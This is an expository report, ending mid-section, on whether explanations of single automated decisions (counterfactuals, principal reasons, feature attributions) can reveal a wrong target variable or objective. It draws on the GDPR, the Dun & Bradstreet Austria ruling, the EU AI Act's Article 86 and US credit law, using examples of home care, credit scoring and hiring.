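# Whether explanations of single decisions can reveal that an AI system's objective is wrong

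## What decision-level explanations say, and how an objective can be wrong

Banks, employers and public offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. The model learns from past records to predict some quantity, such as the chance that a borrower will miss a payment, and the organisation acts on the prediction. People turned down by such a system increasingly have a legal right to learn why. They typically get a decision-level explanation, an account of how the facts in their file led to their result. That account can be accurate in every detail even though the system predicts or rewards the wrong thing, and the person reading it may well be unable to tell.

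### From a purpose to a decision

Suppose a town's social care office has more applicants for home care than carers to send. Its purpose is to help the people who can least manage alone, so its decisions should follow need for care. Need is a *construct*, something a decision should follow but nobody can measure directly. The office has several years of visit logs, so it picks the hours of care each past client received as its *target variable*, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict.

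Next, a training program adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions for past clients come close to the hours in the logs. When a new person applies, the model uses her age, diagnoses, household and earlier care to calculate a score, here a predicted number of hours. The office refuses anyone whose score is below a threshold it has set. Both the training and the threshold reflect a judgement about how bad it is to send a carer to someone who would have coped, compared with leaving a frail person without one. The target variable, this judgement about errors and the threshold together make up the system's *objective*.

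Hours delivered are an unreliable measure of need. Some past clients got few hours because they needed little care, but others got few because a daughter did the work, they lived where no carer's round went, or they never liked to ask. The logs don't show which clients were which, so a model that reproduces them perfectly will rank a neglected client as low as a healthy one.

A target variable that stands in for a construct in this way is a *proxy target*. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the vocabulary of constructs from the social sciences into computer science. One of its examples, which closely resembles the home-care office, is models that pick patients for extra medical support. These models treat cost of care as a measure of need, although patients with poorer access to care run up different costs from other patients with equal needs.

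Substitutions like this are common. In banking, for example, "creditworthiness" becomes the probability of missing a payment on a loan (*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, 2023). For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target, and found that they mostly made do with existing data. They weighed a candidate target's validity against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, whether it would carry over to other settings and what resources it required. Some switched targets when their original choice fell short on one of these criteria. A target variable can therefore be chosen because it is predictable, since its fit to the construct is only one of several considerations. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) applies ethical scrutiny to this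 choice as well as to whether the finished model discriminates.

### What can go wrong

A refusal from the home-care office can be wrong for quite different reasons.

| Fault | How it might look in the home-care office | Specification error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong target variable | The model predicts hours delivered, and people with unpaid help at home logged few hours however frail they were | Yes |
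| Omitted aim | The office also wants to relieve exhausted relatives, but nothing in the target variable reflects their state | Yes |
| Wrong error costs or threshold | The cut-off makes a wasted visit count as heavily as a frail person left alone | Yes |
| Learned shortcut | One hospital's referral form carries its own code, and the model relies on the code in place of the patient's condition | No |
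| Forbidden input | The model uses ethnicity, or recovers it from the postcode | No |
| Data error | A clerk has recorded a widow as living with her husband | No |
| Misprediction by a sound model | The applicant has a rare illness that follows a different course from anything in the logs | No |

A *specification error* is a mismatch between the objective as built and the purpose the system should serve. One way to identify such errors is to ask which problems would remain if a model predicted logged hours perfectly from error-free files. The office would still pass over the frail man whose daughter looked after him, ignore the daughter, and draw its line in the wrong place. The misprediction would disappear, along with the harm from the clerk's slip and from the referral code. Forbidden inputs are an exception to this test. A perfect predictor could still rely on ethnicity, but this isn't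 a specification error because the complaint is about which information the system may use, whatever its objective.

Wrong targets and omitted aims overlap. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives a clear example of a wrong target, an employer who measures "employee quality" by past salary and so builds existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups, into the definition of a good worker. An omitted aim is more a problem of incompleteness, which Jacobs and Wallach discuss under *content validity*, the extent to which a measure captures the whole of its construct. Income, for instance, reflects only part of socioeconomic status, since an artist with a large fortune and small earnings has a higher status than her income suggests. Developers can address such gaps by combining several outcomes into one target, as some of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees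 did.

Errors in costs and thresholds are easy to overlook because the predictions may still be accurate. Suppose a lender loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. It should then lend only when the chance of default is below one in ten. If it sets the cut-off at one in fifty, it will refuse many borrowers it should accept, even if its estimates of their risk are accurate.

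Another fault is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason, even when the target variable is right. In a standard example from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The aim of sorting messages by topic was sound, but the classifier reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages partly by using the word "Posting", which belonged to the message headers. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

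*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives one invented example of a data error and one of a misprediction. In the first, a bank denies Aisha a mortgage because it holds an outdated or miscalculated debt-to-income ratio for her. In the second, a model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan, because it has learned, reasonably, that vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the general pattern doesn't hold for him.

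Some real faults are hard to classify. In an example that Jacobs and Wallach take from Human Rights Watch, the British benefits system Universal Credit totalled a claimant's wages over a rolling month, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. Both payments were real and the error was systematic, but it belongs with the data errors because it was in how the system computed an input. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* raises the possibility that a target variable is less accurate for some groups than for others. In that case, bad data is hard to distinguish from a bad target.

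The word "proxy" is confusing here because it has two uses. The postcode in the table is a *proxy feature*, an input that carries information about another attribute. Hours delivered are a *proxy target*. Deleting the postcode may remove a route by which ethnicity affects the score, but the office would still be predicting hours.

### Four forms of explanation

Suppose the office has just refused an application from a woman who lives with her son and had one care visit a week last year. It could explain the refusal to her in any of four common ways.

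*Principal reasons* come from United States credit law, which requires a lender to name the main factors behind a refusal. A similar notice about home care might read, "The main reasons for this decision were your level of previous care and your household situation." The credit rules require no specific number of reasons, according to the official interpretation by the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, report that lenders keep to four in practice. They also describe two methods that the official guidance suggests for choosing the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The notice can be vague, since a lender may write "length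 of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision, such as "If you had had three care visits a week last year instead of one, the office would have approved your application." It is more precise than a principal reason. Barocas and colleagues describe principal reasons as closer to a justification, since they tell people which factors counted against them, and counterfactuals as closer to guidance on how to get another result. An applicant who hears only about the easiest change may never learn of a more serious factor that counted against her.

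*Feature attributions* give every input a score for its contribution to one output: "Your few visits last year lowered your predicted hours by four, and your age raised them by one." LIME, one of the two dominant methods, was introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in the paper with the newsgroup classifier. It makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and reports the few largest weights. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. These weights describe the model's behaviour for cases close to this patient's, so a feature that matters here may matter little elsewhere.

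SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts at the model's average prediction and brings in the facts of the case one by one. Each fact gets the credit for the change in expected prediction when it arrives. Because the order of arrival can alter the credit, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The contributions then add up exactly to the gap between the average prediction and this one. For a model that is itself a weighted sum of independent features, the contribution of feature $i$ is simply

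$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

where $w_i$ is the weight the model gives the feature, $x_i$ is the person's value and $E[x_i]$ is the average value. A large score therefore means that the model cares about the feature and that the person is unusual in it.

An *anchor* is a rule that almost guarantees a result by itself, such as "People who live with a relative and had at most one visit a week last year are refused in at least 95 of 100 cases, whatever else is in their file." *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the form. Its program holds the rule's conditions fixed, varies the rest of the case at random, and checks how often the model's output stays the same. The rule qualifies if that share reaches a set level, 95% in the paper's examples. One anchor for a loan-risk model was a credit score of 649 or less, which was enough for the prediction "bad loan". For scores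 in the middle range, an anchor also had to include the size of the loan.

### How a program finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the search for counterfactuals its best-known form. Their sample explanation tells a refused borrower with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To see where such a figure comes from, it helps to begin, as they do, with the way a model learns:

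$$\arg\min_{w}\ \ell(f_w(x_i),\,y_i) + \rho(w)$$

Here $x_i$ is the file of person $i$ in the training data and $y_i$ is the recorded outcome, or label. The model $f_w$ uses its weights $w$ to turn a file into a prediction. The loss $\ell$ measures how far predictions are from labels, and the regulariser $\rho(w)$ is a penalty on the weights that discourages needlessly complicated models. Training looks for the weights that minimise the total across the training data.

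The search for a counterfactual keeps the finished weights fixed and varies the file:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f_w(x') - y')^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

Now $x_i$ is the file of the person who wants an explanation, $x'$ is an altered version of it, and $y'$ is the output she would have liked, such as a score at the threshold. The squared term is the gap between the model's output for the altered file and the desired output, and $d(x_i, x')$ is the distance between the altered file and the real one. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the gap matters relative to the distance. In practice the program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again, until the model's output for the altered file is close enough to the desired one. Starting from different random points can yield several counterfactuals for the same person.

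Distance needs a definition, because pounds of income and years in a job have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the features and $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, that is, how far people typically lie from the middle value. If incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median and job tenures two years from it, then £5,000 more income and one more year in the job each add half a unit of distance. Summing absolute differences also favours solutions that change a few features and leave the rest alone, which keeps the resulting sentence short.

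The explanation a person gets depends heavily on how distance is measured. The same paper describes a small network trained to predict law students' first-year grades, and looks at what would have given each student an average score. With plain squared distances, the explanation for a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 was that 8.4 would have been enough. When each feature was rescaled by its spread, the answer was 2.9 and a much higher entrance exam score.

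The training formula uses the recorded outcome $y_i$, but the search does not. In the home-care office, $y_i$ is the logged hours, which affect the applicant's letter only through the weights they helped to set.

### Detecting a wrong objective from one's own case

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the next one. *Contestation* means challenging the decision, or the system behind it, as wrong. *Recourse* is what a person can change to get a better decision next time, taking the system as given. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, and contestation as backward-looking and adversarial, since the organisation may prefer that nobody finds the error. They define contestability more narrowly than this report does, as covering demands to revoke a single decision. They treat the drift between a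 construct and its target variable separately, as part of justifying the model as a whole, which is the responsibility of developers and the deciding authority.

The woman who lives with her son can use her counterfactual to seek recourse or to contest the decision. It is nearly useless for recourse, since it amounts to advice to get more care in order to qualify for care. If she wants to contest the decision, the counterfactual is at least odd enough that she might begin to suspect the office is counting past visits when it should be looking at how she lives. But she might just as well conclude that past visits are sensible evidence of need and that other people must be worse off, or suspect a mistake in her file.

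The applicant's position also differs from a developer's. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the metrics developers can optimise often differ from the goals they care about, and suggest that someone who sees a recommender system give heavy weight to clickbait features might therefore choose a less accurate model. A developer knows the metric and can look at as many cases as she likes. The applicant can't see the logs or anyone else's result, and has only a letter or two, knowledge of her own life, and whatever the office has announced about its purpose.

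The question is whether a person in this position, given explanations with high *fidelity* (ones that closely match what the model computes), can gain good grounds for believing that the objective is wrong. She needs neither proof nor knowledge of the right objective. She can have reason to think that hours delivered are a poor stand-in for need without knowing what the office should predict instead. Huang and Grote distinguish a *triggering* standard, which requires enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review, from an *overturn* standard, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard for contestability. Evidence that meets it would also count here, provided the review can examine the objective as well as her file. The same letter could also mislead her, if a tidy list of relevant-looking factors persuades her that a system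 with the wrong objective is sound.

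## What the law requires people to be told

Someone who suspects that a system has the wrong objective depends on what the organisation has to disclose. An applicant to the home-care office could judge the objective directly if told three facts: the model predicts hours of care (its target variable), those hours come from old visit logs (the source of its training labels), and the office means to help the people in greatest need (its purpose). European data protection law, the European Union's AI Act and United States credit law all entitle people to some account of a decision, but none of them clearly entitles the applicant to all three facts.

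### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand a human reviewer, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decisions, that law must provide the safeguards.

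Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, anyone subject to a decision covered by Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The regulation doesn't define "logic", which could mean only the steps that turned a person's file into a score, or could also include the choice of what to score. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If caseworkers really make up their own minds after seeing the score, Article 22 may not apply, and then the law doesn't guarantee this information.

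### A refused phone contract

The main ruling on the phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court. A woman, CK, wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract at €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells credit ratings, had found her not creditworthy enough.

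CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the rating firm to explain the logic. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her any more. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was too little for her to understand how the firm had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour. The decision became final, but the firm sent nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying the firm had already met its obligation.

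She then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which noticed that the information the firm had sent her, including the score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had rated her unfit to take on a payment of €10 a month. The court saw clear signs that the firm's information was factually wrong. It appointed an expert to work out the minimum that the firm should disclose, who produced the list below.

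| Item on the expert's list | What CK could check with it |
| --- | --- |
| Her own data, such as date of birth, address and sex | Whether the facts were right, and whether the firm had used one it shouldn't have |
| The mathematical formula behind the score | Whether "equal weighting" was true |
| The value she received for each factor | Which factors had lowered her score |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | Whether being a year older, say, would have put her in another band |
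| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Whether the firm had treated her like everyone else |

With the information on this list, CK could have recalculated her score and caught a data error, a forbidden input or an arithmetic mistake. But the list omits the target variable, which is the outcome the score predicts. The Austrian court described the score as a forecast of the probability of her future behaviour, and the judgment doesn't specify which behaviour. It might be missing a loan payment, paying a bill late or having a debt sent to a collector, and the last depends partly on which customers creditors choose to pursue. The list also omits the past records from which the firm might have learned its formula, and the cut-off that the phone company applied to the score.

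The list could still have raised suspicions about the objective. If address turned out to count for as much as everything else together, CK could reasonably have doubted that the score had much to do with her own habits. Even "equal weighting" is a small clue, because some facts predict better than others, so training on past outcomes seldom produces equal weights. If the firm's statement was accurate, somebody may have set the weights by hand, without a target variable. But seeing this takes some knowledge of statistics, and CK had no reason to think of it.

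The mismatch between CK's good score and the refusal was a much plainer warning and easily justified a review, but it didn't show what had gone wrong. The rating firm might have sent her a different score from the one it gave the phone company, or the phone company might have set its cut-off unreasonably high. Only the high cut-off would be a specification error, and the rating firm might not know about it.

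### What the Court of Justice accepted as enough

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much information counts as meaningful. It worried that if CK couldn't check the firm's answer, any company could reply with false information. Its questions mentioned the input data, the parameters and their influence on the rating, the origin of the parameters, and the reason for the particular rating. Like the expert's list, they didn't name the target variable.

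The judges read the word "logic" broadly, noting that the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR use terms that translate as "procedure" and "principles". On their reading, Article 15(1)(h) covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which an organisation uses personal data to reach a result automatically. They said the article gives people a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22, since nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

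The judges ruled that an organisation can't just send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data the system used. The Court of Justice's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the system used them.

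For profiling like CK's, the judges wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The judges did not require one, and they left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be adequate in this case.

If the rating firm had told CK, "With an address in another district, you would have passed," she would have learned that her address mattered, and perhaps that it mattered too much. She would still not have known what the score predicted or whose records the firm had used to build it. If such an explanation can satisfy Article 15(1)(h), a company can comply without saying what its score predicts.

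The ruling requires more if the actual profiling gave a different result from the one the firm reported to CK, because the firm then has to explain the difference. This requirement helps with faults that cause visible contradictions, but a wrong target variable usually causes none. The home-care office, for example, can predict logged hours for every applicant, report every score correctly and refuse people exactly as its rules require.

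The judges also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access wherever it would compromise a business secret, and the judges held that this blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A judge could therefore read material that CK never sees, possibly including the target variable. But the duty to hand over material applies only to information that Article 15(1)(h) already covers, so whether the target variable falls under "logic" still has to be settled first.

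### The argument that "logic" includes the objective

There is a reasonable case that the law requires an explanation to identify what the system predicts. It is hard to describe a procedure for obtaining a result without identifying the result, and "we calculated your score" barely identifies it. The GDPR defines profiling as the use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for instance to predict their economic situation or performance at work. On this view, an explanation of profiling that omits what is being predicted leaves out the central principle. European guidelines that the Court of Justice cited also support this view, since under them organisations should find simple ways to convey the rationale behind a decision or the criteria for it.

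Under the judgment, the right of access should also let people check that an organisation is using their data lawfully, as well as that the data are correct. The GDPR's purpose-limitation rule requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 15 separately entitles people to know the purposes of the processing. If the home-care office collected medical details to assess need, an applicant could argue that she can't check whether it used them for that purpose until she knows that the model predicts hours.

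The weak point is that an organisation can state its purpose broadly. Ordinary statements such as "to assess your need for care" and "to assess your creditworthiness" name the construct but don't disclose the target variable, the recorded quantity that stands in for it. A stated purpose still gives an applicant a standard to compare the system with, because she can check whether the factors in her explanation fit that purpose. But she has to guess the target variable that those factors are used to predict.

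The source of the training labels is even harder to bring within Article 15. At one point the judges referred to the logic concerning the use of "personal data and other data", which is broad enough to include the records of earlier clients. But in their conclusion they defined the right as an explanation of how the organisation used the personal data of the person asking, and the visit logs used to train the model are about other people. The GDPR does entitle someone to know where an organisation got her data if it didn't get them from her, but that right doesn't cover the source of other people's data.

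A lawyer could plausibly argue for the wider reading, and the broad passages of the judgment support it. But an applicant can't count on it, because under the same judgment a statement about changes to her own data may be enough.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, apart from safety components of critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services, rate creditworthiness or select job applicants. Article 86 doesn't use the word "solely", so a caseworker's own decision can qualify if it rests on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers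 harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

She can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The main elements concern her own case, but the explanation of the system's role could reveal the target variable if the office wrote, for example, "The system predicts how many hours of care you would receive, and we normally refuse people below four." The office could also write, "The system calculates a need score, which our caseworker takes into account." Article 86 doesn't make clear whether the second version would be enough. The article also applies only where other European law doesn't already provide the right, so for fully automated decisions an applicant would normally turn to the GDPR first.

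The Act explicitly requires developers of high-risk systems to document the objective. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended Act, lists the technical documentation they must prepare. They must record the system's intended purpose and "what the system is designed to optimise for", give the rationale for its main design choices, describe where the training data came from and how people labelled them, and explain why its performance measures are appropriate. If the developer of the home-care model completed this documentation honestly, it would disclose the hours, the visit logs and the purpose.

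But the developer prepares these documents for regulators. An applicant with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. The authority can investigate a system that appears to endanger fundamental rights and order changes to it even if it complies with the Act. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask the authority for the documents. A complaint could therefore lead a regulator to read the system's objective in the documents, but only if the letter to the applicant first gave her a well-founded suspicion. A wrong target variable is not in itself a breach of the Act.

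### When Article 86 takes effect

The European Union postponed much of the Act shortly before it was due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It isn't obvious how this affected Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* and a summary by the law firm Cooley list which provisions moved and which didn't, but neither mentions Article 86.

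Under Article 113, as amended, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. The postponed provisions are Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which isn't among the exceptions, so formally it has applied since that date.

Two other provisions remove most of Article 86's effect for now. Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, but Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III and so doesn't depend on the classification rule.

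Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It concerns high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III", which for Annex III systems is most naturally read as 2 December 2027. Apart from the Act's outright prohibitions, the Act binds the operators of those systems, including the organisations that build them and those that use them, only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Any system refusing people in October 2026 is in service before then. Read literally, the provision means that a bank using such a system does not yet have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation, and won't have to after December 2027 unless the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the home-care office's, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

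The wording is open to some dispute because different sections of Chapter III start on different dates. The European Union's explanation of this grace period also mostly concerns whether developers can keep selling an existing model without new certification. A court might decide that the grace period was never meant to deprive individuals of an explanation. Still, the better reading of the text is that Article 86 has formally begun to apply but has no practical effect until the high-risk duties apply. The documentation duty is in Section 2 of Chapter III, so it is delayed as well.

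In the meantime, the GDPR is the more useful law. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and two product-safety regulations, but not the GDPR. Separate proposals would change the GDPR, but according to usd, a consultancy, they are still going through the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027. Articles 15 and 22 therefore still read as they did when the Court of Justice interpreted them.

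### Refusal notices in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. This duty is less open to interpretation. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so it doesn't depend on whether the decision was "solely" automated, as the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do.

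The principal reasons a lender must give don't include the outcome that the score predicts or the records used to train the model, and the duty to give reasons doesn't require the lender to justify its choice of objective. One point in the official interpretation, in the version that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan examined in 2019, helps the applicant. The lender must disclose its actual reasons even when she may not see how they relate to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. She may therefore receive an odd reason that makes her wonder what the lender is measuring.

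The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted, which works against the applicant. For example, a credit card company that trains its model to predict profit from interest will tend to turn away careful people who pay off their balance every month. One of its principal reasons might be the low balances on their existing accounts. A notice that said "balances too low" would be startling, and a strong hint that the company isn't trying to avoid defaults. But the notice can truthfully say only "balances on existing accounts", and most readers will probably assume that they owe too much.

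### What people have received

American lenders usually give four reasons for a decision, and these may leave out the one factor that would have looked strange, especially when many factors each contribute a little.

CK's case shows how little a company in Europe may send in reply to an access request and still satisfy an enforcement body. In October 2019, CK won a court ruling that a score and the words "equal weighting" were not a sufficient explanation, but the City of Vienna later accepted them as one. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after that ruling, and the case then had to return to Vienna for a decision on what the firm should tell her. This is a single dispute that reached the courts because it had gone badly, so it doesn't show what a typical reply looks like.

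## Arguments about whether reasons for one decision can challenge its aim

CK, the Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract, got almost no answer from the firm that had rated her. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists usually argue about an easier case, in which the organisation replies promptly and its explanation accurately reflects the model. They disagree about whether the person could use that explanation to challenge the system's aim, or only to object to how it handled their file.

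### The hopeful case

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) trace the need for explanations to gaps in how people define a problem for a machine. Developers can measure a model's accuracy, but they often can't write down everything else they want from it, such as safety or fairness. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this *incompleteness* and distinguish it from uncertainty. Someone tracking a missile may be unsure where it is, but she can quantify that uncertainty and calculate with it, which she can't do with a goal the developers left out.

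One of their examples is a clinical system built to control cholesterol, whose objective leaves out whether patients will keep taking the treatment. They argue that explanations are one way to show the effects of such gaps. A doctor might read that the system chose a drug because of a patient's cholesterol readings, remember that the patient had abandoned the last two prescriptions, and realise that the system didn't factor this in.

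However, the doctor has to notice that the patient's habits are missing from the explanation's list of factors that affected the recommendation. The patient would probably see a list of sensible medical facts. Doshi-Velez and Kim also hypothesize that people looking for bias may need to know a model's general patterns, whereas an explanation of one decision suits someone who wants that decision justified. If so, their argument supports explanations of whole models more than it supports the letters applicants receive.

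Wachter and colleagues make a more practical case for counterfactuals. An applicant who learns that her low income led to a refusal can object that the bank's figure is wrong or incomplete. Otherwise she might have to check tens of thousands of records, because the GDPR lets her correct errors but doesn't oblige the bank to identify the records that mattered most. Wachter and colleagues also mention "problematic inferences" as a ground for complaint, but their examples concern inaccurate data. They think understanding why a system treats income as relevant may be desirable but isn't strictly necessary for contesting a decision based on it. They concede that counterfactuals may not be enough when someone needs the rationale for a decision.

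The effect of a challenge also depends on who or what makes the second decision. Wachter and colleagues describe four possible readings of the right to contest in Article 22. A person could make a new decision, either ignoring the model's output or taking it into account, or the system could decide again, with or without a person checking the data. If the home-care office reran the same model on a file that was already correct, the applicant would get the same refusal. A caseworker who ignored the model might send her a carer, but the office would still rank everyone else by predicted hours.

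Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, asks for more. She bases the right on *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to fit their conduct to the decision-makers' rules. This matters especially in hierarchical institutions that people have not chosen to join. Vredenburgh argues that protecting this ability requires both causal and normative explanations of the rules, and that the burden is tolerable. A causal explanation covers how a refusal came about, while a normative one, in the usual sense, gives the reasons that are supposed to support the rule. On that reading, the home-care office would have to defend its decision to rank people by hours, which neither a counterfactual nor a list of principal reasons does.

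### When an explanation clashes with intuition

A reader given an explanation of a decision still has to judge whether the decision was wrong. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually do this by intuition, comparing the factors in the explanation with their existing ideas about what should matter. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. An applicant who read "If you had been a Capricorn, we would have approved your loan" could see without statistics that something was wrong.

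Selbst and Barocas distinguish *inscrutable* models, whose rules are too complicated to follow, from *nonintuitive* models, where people can follow the rules but can't reason about why they would hold. Credit law, the GDPR and most explanation techniques deal with inscrutability. A clear description of a nonintuitive rule still gives the reader little basis for judging it. They write that intuition can pick out obviously good and bad rules, but that machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns nobody would have imagined, which are "not obviously right or wrong, but simply strange."

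A wrong target variable poses a different problem, because the explanation may seem reasonable. Age, diagnoses and earlier care help predict both how many hours of care an applicant will receive and how much care she needs, so she has no reason to be surprised that these factors counted. The two predictions may differ in how much weight each factor gets, but she is unlikely to have firm intuitions about that.

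A clash is therefore useful evidence, but its strength depends on how much more often systems with the wrong objective produce odd reasons than systems with the right one do. An applicant can't estimate this from a single letter, but she can still ask for a review without first ruling out every innocent explanation.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI tries to help people assess whether a decision is justified. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) think that this research offers people the wrong thing. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between a *motivating reason*, which is what moved someone to act, and a *normative reason*, which is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects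 that he has a blood-borne disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. This completely explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

The home-care office's letter has the same limitation. It describes how facts about the applicant led to a low prediction, and that description would be equally accurate whether hours were a good or bad measure of need. To judge the measure, the applicant would have to know that the office had chosen hours and compare that choice with a standard from outside the model, such as the office's duty to help the frail. A *justification* would give reasons why the office should rank people this way.

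Babic and colleagues give the example of a flu outbreak in which doctors commit to treating the sickest patients first. The doctors would have to check whether they had done so and whether they had used the best measure of sickness. If Black patients turned out to be four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment, white patients might really be sicker, or sickness might be harder to identify in Black patients. In the second case, the doctors would have reason to doubt their measure. They would discover the disparity by looking at refusals across many patients. An explanation given to a single refused patient could accurately cite her low sickness score without revealing the disparity.

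Another of their examples is less favourable to their argument. To show that understanding a system isn't enough for trusting it, they imagine a transparent and otherwise fair organ-allocation program that penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. A patient could learn about the penalty from an explanation of her own case, and she would then have an excellent objection. Explanations can expose an unjustifiable rule if the offending factor is one of the inputs. The home-care office's choice of hours as its target isn't an input, so no change to the applicant's file would reveal it.

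Babic and colleagues also compare justification to an appeal, in which senior judges review the reasons in the lower court's written opinion and generally don't ask what really moved the judge. Such a review would be a poor way to look for a wrong objective, because the office could publish excellent reasons for putting the neediest people first while its model still predicted hours. A justification helps here only if it defends the objective the system actually has. Babic and colleagues accept that a justification is worse if it is misleading, but the applicant would need some way to find out that it was misleading.

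Part of the dispute concerns fidelity, or whether an explanation accurately describes the model, which is separate from whether the model's aim is right. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call after-the-fact explanations "fool's gold" and recommend models that people can interpret directly, where these are good enough. That would prevent an explanation from misdescribing the model, but a simple model that predicts hours of care still has the same wrong target as a complicated one.

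### Three applicants with a case to make

Huang and Grote examine what a rejected applicant could do with a counterfactual. Their example is Kyle Behm, a real applicant for low-skilled service jobs who was involved in a discrimination lawsuit. The complaint was that the employers' algorithm counted personality tests that had no bearing on his performance, and so rejected people for conditions such as his bipolar disorder. Behm needed to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview, because he had no case if it would not have. Even if it would, he still had to show that his illness had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have had no such evidence.

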